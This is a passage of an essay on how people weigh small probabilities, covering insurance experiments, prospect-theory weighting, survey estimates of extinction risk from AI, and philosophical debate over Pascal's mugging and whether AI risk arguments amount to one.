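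One explanation is that people ignore risks below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) proposed this after people in laboratory studies bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. But in a later experiment with real losses and the expected loss held constant, participants bought more insurance against the rarer loss.

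Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest a reason for a threshold that doesn't depend on people distorting probabilities. Finding out how likely a flood is takes time and effort, and a person may reasonably expect that the answer won't be worth it. A car owner choosing a deductible has already decided to buy insurance and has the options in front of them, whereas many homeowners never consider the risk of a flood. They may also have lived in the same place for decades without a flood, and as the description-experience gap suggests, people who rely on their own experience tend to give rare events too little influence.

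Some people can also ignore a risk that others overweight. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected 4 cents. The same split appeared in a second experiment with a 1% chance of a $40 loss, and it was still there after 50 rounds.

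*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar split with large stakes and very small probabilities. When participants had only vague information about the probability, fewer refused to pay and the rest offered more. Vagueness seems to make people take a rare loss more seriously, which is relevant to risks that nobody can measure.

A split like this makes an average weighting curve misleading. If half of a group gives a 1% risk no weight and the other half gives it a weight of 0.08, the average is 0.04, which matches the 1992 formula for losses but describes nobody in the group.

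Stating the risk over a longer period may help the people who ignore it. A 1% annual chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance over 30 years, which is harder to dismiss. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested this approach in six experiments with real payoffs and found that its effect was just as large when people decided from experience.

### Outcomes that people dread or long for

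Prospect theory assumes that a probability has the same weight whatever the outcome is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) challenged this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked students to choose between $50 and the opportunity to meet and kiss their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 70% chose the money. When each had a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss. Other participants said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median was $1 for a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

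Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weighting curve is more distorted for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. But a shock also differs from $20 in having no numerical value, so people can't calculate 1% of it as they can 1% of $20. In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued that this difference between money and other outcomes, more than emotion, makes people insensitive to probability. Their explanation fits well with Oprea's finding that people distort percentages when a calculation is hard, even when no risk is involved.

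The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term probability neglect in 2002 for reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. Despite its name, this differs from ignoring a small probability. The participants who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock treated a small chance almost like a near-certainty, while an uninsured homeowner may be treating a small chance as zero.

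Feelings could lead some people to overreact to a tiny risk and others to ignore it. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) reject the usual assumption that people decide by combining the likelihood of each outcome with its desirability, and give emotion a larger role. On that view, someone who vividly imagines a flood may overpay for insurance while a neighbour who feels no alarm buys none, even if both estimate the same probability.

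### How likely people think extinction from AI is

Nobody can give survey respondents the true probability that AI will cause human extinction. Surveys on this question therefore measure what people believe, or at least what they are willing to write down, rather than decision weights.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

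The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 2%. It then questioned people from the same sample again, but first showed them the probabilities of other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They answered in the form "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

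Respondents were asked how probable extinction is, not how much to care about it, so this drop concerns estimation. It has no single clear cause, because the institute changed the answer format and supplied the examples at the same time. Percentages may lead people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of very rare events may lead them towards tiny fractions.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger was unsure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they just meant that it was very low, we can't infer much about their beliefs from either 2%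 or 1 in 30 million.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. But nobody can check an estimate of extinction against statistics like those for stings.

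As of the September 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less than the public's did, because experts have often settled on a figure beforehand and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. It is unknown how much less, but even a tenfold drop in their estimates would matter. Karger also mentioned a project led by Pavel Atanasov, in which early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of rare events than others.

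Question format is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement among well-informed people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament did little to change either side's view. In a later project, Karger's team brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the AI risk by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the first group gave 40% and the second 30% for a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years.

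Newer estimates are mostly higher, though the questions differ. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. That question had no deadline and included permanent, severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero.

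In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put a similar question to people attending a talk at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median response rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. These people had chosen to attend, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The lowest available answer was "under 5%", so people who put the risk at 4% and at 1 in 30 million would have ticked the same box.

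Polls that ask about priorities avoid the difficulty with small numbers. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. At the Harvard talk, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. These answers can't show how likely people think extinction is, because someone might reasonably prioritize a 1% risk.

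Some of the figures in public discussion are not small. The Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks in its headline whether it is still worth investing in a pension. Its subheading puts the odds of human survival at almost 90% and advises readers to make the most of it. A 10% chance is well within the range that the usual experiments cover. The table applies the 1992 curve for losses to several of these estimates, assuming that a person believes the figure.

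| Estimated probability | Who gave it | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | Public, after seeing examples | 0.000007 | About 200 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.021 | 5.5 |
| 2% | Public, using percentages | 0.062 | 3.1 |
| 3% | Experts, 2022 | 0.081 | 2.7 |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| 10% | Irish Times headline | 0.170 | 1.7 |
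| 50% | Harvard audience, before the talk | 0.454 | 0.9 |

Tversky and Kahneman estimated this curve from gambles over modest sums of money, so the weights are only a rough guide to how anyone would treat extinction, and the top row is far outside the range they vouched for. Still, the curve gives little support to the idea that people worry about a 10% risk mainly because they overweight small probabilities. It less than doubles the influence of a 10% risk and slightly reduces that of a 50% risk.

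The curve also implies that people will undervalue partial reductions in risk. Halving the probability of disaster from 10% to 5% would lower its decision weight by only about a third.

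## Pascal's mugging and the charge against AI risk arguments

Few people would think it odd to act on a 10% or even a 1% risk of disaster. The philosophical puzzles concern much smaller probabilities, where the size of the payoff is the only reason to act.

### From the wager to the mugging

In the seventeenth century, Pascal argued in *The Wager* that people should bet on God's existence because "what you stake is finite" and the prize is an eternity of happiness. An infinite prize multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God is. Critics can easily reply that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that a bet on any of them has the same infinite expected utility.

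The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky removed the infinity in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers: 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. The case for paying goes as follows:

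1. A good reasoner starts by giving complicated hypotheses lower probabilities than simple ones. In the formal version, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability.
2. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is minute.
3. A very short program can nevertheless describe 3^^^^3, so making the threat this large barely lowers the probability further.
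4. The probability multiplied by the number of lives is therefore still astronomical, and five dollars is a bargain.

The threat gives no reason to pay if the stranger is just as likely to kill those people after getting the money, but the two probabilities would have to match exactly, since any difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would decide the matter. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected utility would lack the human instinct to dismiss the threat.

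Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise and added numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of a tenfold repayment at one in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, Pascal replies that he finds this promise much less believable.

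The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one. Pascal values every happy day equally and has no aversion to risk, so he hands over the wallet. The mugger assures him that no infinities are involved, because his powers are "strictly finite".

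Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's prize is too small to make the original point. He would give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in 10^18, low enough to cancel a prize of 10^18 days. The harder problem needs payoffs that grow far faster than any penalty for complexity reduces their probability.

### What decision weights do to the offer

With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory makes people even easier to mug than Bostrom's Pascal. Consider a one-in-a-trillion chance of $1 trillion, which has an expected value of $1:

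- for tiny probabilities the weight is roughly p^0.61, which here is about one in 21 million
- the value of the prize is (10^12)^0.88, or about 36 billion
- the value of the prospect is their product, about 1,740
- the sure sum with that value is 1,740^(1/0.88), or about $4,800

The price keeps rising as the chance of winning falls and the prize grows in proportion. The table shows this for the 1992 formula, Prelec's formula, and the average parameters in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues. The expected value is $1 in every row.

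| Chance and prize | 1992 formula | Prelec's formula (a = 0.65) | Meta-analysis averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 of $10^6 | $69 | $1,900 | $0.79 |
| 1 in 10^12 of $10^12 | $4,800 | $54 million | $0.64 |
| 1 in 10^18 of $10^18 | $333,000 | $2.8 trillion | $0.52 |

Economists met this problem earlier in the St. Petersburg game, which pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet people would pay only a modest sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this with a concave utility curve.

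Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, showed that the paradox returns under cumulative prospect theory. With a value exponent of 0.88 and a weighting exponent of 0.61, each prize adds about 21% more to the total than the one before, so the total grows without limit. It stays finite only if the value exponent is smaller than the weighting exponent, and six of the eight sets of published estimates that Blavatskyy lists do not meet this condition. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that even a lottery with a finite expected value can have an infinite subjective value, and they proposed a new weighting function that prevents this. Under Prelec's formula, the weight falls more slowly than any power of the probability, so lowering the value exponent cannot solve the problem.

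The meta-analysis averages, a value exponent of 0.67 and a weighting exponent of 0.68, fall just on the safe side of Blavatskyy's line. Whether the price grows without limit or slowly shrinks therefore depends on the second decimal place of numbers that researchers estimated from far more ordinary gambles. Weighting more clearly raises the price of a given ticket. With a value exponent of 0.67 and no weighting, the one-in-a-trillion ticket would be worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent, so even these moderate weights multiply its price by several hundred thousand. Weighting has a similar effect on threats. Under the 1992 curve for losses, people would pay about $390 to escape a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $1 trillion.

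According to prospect theory, people who refuse the mugger have usually treated the tiny chance that he is telling the truth as zero during the editing phase. That would be simple neglect, the same habit that leaves some homeowners without flood insurance, and their refusal would be right only by luck.

Prospect theory also assumes that people believe the probabilities they are given, but nobody has reason to believe a mugger. He profits from lying and can make a bigger promise just as easily as a small one. Bostrom's Pascal argues sensibly as long as he lowers his probability estimate with each new promise, but loses the argument once he commits to a single estimate for all of them. Lottery sales suggest that distrust is part of the reason people refuse the mugger, since millions of people buy a one-in-300-million chance when they trust the operator to pay out. People probably also refuse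 because they neglect tiny probabilities, but distrust is easier to defend because it gives a reason to treat the mugger differently from the risk of a flood.

### Ways to refuse, and their costs

One way to justify refusing is to put a ceiling on utility. If no outcome can be more than a million times as good as keeping the wallet, a one-in-a-quadrillion promise is never worth accepting, whatever the mugger offers. But near the ceiling, further benefits count for almost nothing, so someone who already expects a very good future would pass up the chance to save billions more lives to avoid a minute extra risk. A ceiling on total welfare can even favour an option that gives every person lower expected welfare, because if one coin toss decides everyone's fortune, the ceiling makes the good result count for less than the sum of its benefits.

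Another answer, suggested by Pascal's first instinct, is to let the probability fall as the promised stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a precise version, which the Wikipedia entry *Pascal's mugging* describes as a "leverage penalty". Hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of N people, so the starting probability of being in that position should be about 1 in N. Multiplying that probability by N lives gives a modest expected value. Yudkowsky replied that the penalty can exclude hypotheses that deserve to be taken seriously. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, a victim would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even if he opened a hole in the sky to prove his powers.

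Without some such penalty, the problem extends well beyond muggers. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that for a wide class of unbounded utility functions, a reasoner who gives every hypothesis some probability cannot assign any action a definite expected utility. The sum that would define it does not converge, as in the St. Petersburg game.

The simplest policy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a modern version in 2019, largely to avoid conclusions like the mugger's. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) gives a principled reason for having a threshold, which is that very small probabilities break an assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that the exact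 line remains somewhat arbitrary.

A worse difficulty is that any risk can be divided into risks small enough to ignore. On a rough estimate for Britain, crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone following Buffon's rule would ignore that risk every time, yet crossing that way once a day for 50 years adds up to a 14% chance of injury. The rule therefore needs a principle for deciding which risks to count together, and the verdict will often depend more on that principle than on the threshold.

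Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory has a serious cost. Start with a very good outcome for sure. Reduce its probability by 1% of its current value and make the outcome vastly better. That looks like an improvement, and so does doing it again. After about 3,440 steps the probability is below one in a quadrillion. If each step is an improvement, and improvements add up, the final long shot beats the original certainty. A theory must therefore do one of these things:

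- accept the long shot, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless
- hold that at some step no gain, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability, which they call timid
- deny that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C

Francis's *Summary* illustrates timidity with a person who sits at home without toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops, and recklessness with one who borrows from a loan shark to pay for tomorrow's lottery party. Putting a ceiling on utility is a form of timidity, while maximizing expected utility without a ceiling is reckless.

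Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism, the reckless option, in 2022, although he admits his intuition is against it. He compares spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria with giving it to research that has a one in 10^100 chance of creating an enormous number of blissful lives. Expected value favours the research if that number is large enough.

His best-known argument concerns Indology, the study of ancient India. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism but is very unsure how much good and bad happened in the Indus Valley thousands of years ago. If they are unsure enough, the world's total value is at least as likely to pass any given level with the long shot as with the safe option, so it seems they should choose the long shot. Yet they would prefer the safe option if they learned what had happened there, whatever it was. Their choice would depend on unrelated history and go against a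 judgment they know they would reach with more information.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that neither this argument nor a related one from Beckstead and Thomas is persuasive as it stands, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. Weaker versions of the principles still support fanaticism. The argument does show that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but there is also reason to doubt a theory that obliges people to pay muggers.

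### Is the AI argument a mugging?

Critics often compare warnings about AI with Pascal's wager. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow, who had debated the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, described Bengio's case for precautions as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". He asks "how do you know when you've lost?" and argues that companies have spent over $1.4 trillion trying to build superhuman AI, yet no amount of failure would persuade the believers to stop. This is a fair complaint about predictions with no deadline, but the $1.4 trillion went into building AI. Bengio's bet is on making AI safe, which costs far less.

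Some arguments about AI fit the description of Pascal's mugging well. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* openly adopts the principle that "any probability of infinite losses will always outweigh any possible finite gains", though it suggests considering only risks above some level of plausibility. Bostrom has calculated that, given a 1% chance of a sufficiently vast future, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth many times as much as saving a billion lives. Anyone who acted on that calculation alone would have little reason to refuse the mugger.

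Most advocates of AI safety don't argue this way. The charge against them can mean that the risk is tiny, that the estimates rest on weak evidence, or that one person can hardly affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky responds to the complaint that the risk is tiny by arguing that high stakes don't make a probability low. Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and he regrets coining the phrase "Pascal's mugging", which people now apply to any argument with large stakes. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50% for extinction within a decade. Brennan's own guess is nearer 1%, about the share of people with red hair. The survey medians are mostly about that size or larger.

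A commenter on Brennan's essay objected that the tiny probability is really the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and that a high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely. This is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it doesn't apply to an argument that counts only people alive now.

Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic risks, points out that society routinely manages far smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most about one flight in a million. Airlines still train every pilot to handle engine failures. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a risk of at least one in a million as a Pascal's mugging.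 He leaves open whether different rules apply to a risk of one in 10^60.

### When the estimate is a guess

But engineers have failure records, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of extinction from AI have no comparable basis in past cases or theory, and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

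They add that a good track record doesn't help much. If one forecaster always knows the true probability and another is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a standard scoring rule, that the first is better. A habit of inflating tiny risks could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. They worry that multiplying even a 1% guess by billions of lives seems to justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development.

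This is the most serious version of the charge, and it doesn't depend on the probability being small. One reply is to discount a weak estimate and act on what is left. If the experts' median of 3% were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be about one in 3,300, well above Lewis's threshold. But nobody knows the right discount. Brennan also notes that choosing the projects that look best tends to select those whose benefits people have overestimated, especially when the evidence is weak.

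The same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since that effect is no easier to measure. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for laws that restrict companies, but it is a much weaker objection to funding research. They themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

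### The chance of making a difference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2026 that both sides often discuss the wrong probability. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for a wallet. The baseline risk of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The relevant probability is the difference-making probability, the chance that handing over the wallet saves everyone who would otherwise have gone to hell. So a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is not enough on its own to rebut the charge that arguments about AI risk are Pascal's muggings.

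Thornley nevertheless thinks the probability of making a difference on AI is high enough, because the situation is unsettled and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support, since most people can't change a president's mind through a chain of acquaintances.

The case for acting on a tiny probability is stronger when the action is part of a collective effort. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, observes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If 1,000 mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would account for a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of extinction, or about 8,000 expected lives. A voter in a large national election has similar odds of casting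 the deciding vote, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky points out that in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each contributor accounts for a tiny share of the probability of success. He would call the project Pascalian only if its overall chance of success were tiny.

The 0.1 points are an assumption, however, and research can take a career, far longer than the hour it takes to vote. One sceptic who put a typical safety worker's effect at one in 20,000 still thought this too small to build a life around. People can reasonably disagree about how much to stake on such a long shot.

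Work on AI safety might also do harm, for example by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Thornley accepts that the calculation should include the chance of causing a catastrophe. If a project has a 50-in-a-million chance of averting disaster and a 40-in-a-million chance of causing it, the net reduction in risk is only 10 in a million, and a small error in either figure could mean that the project increases the risk overall. People in the field believe that some respected projects are making things worse, but disagree about which ones.

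In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that the brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing the only vaccine. The stranger says the brewery needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy him a pint. The descendant puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and the rest of the story at one in a million, so the whole story has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But research on existential risk suggests that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even after he allows for a 99% chance that humanity will die out early anyway, it saves a tenth of a life.

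This mugger doesn't have to claim magical powers, because his figure for the size of the future is a serious estimate. He then warns Pascal that every action carries some such risk. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. The two risks don't cancel exactly, so a strict maximiser of expected utility would have to choose a grocer by its effect on human extinction. The stories are absurd because Pascal has no evidence about the size of either effect, or about which is larger. An AI safety project deserves more attention than these stories only if its supporters can give evidence that it lowers the risk of extinction more than it raises it.
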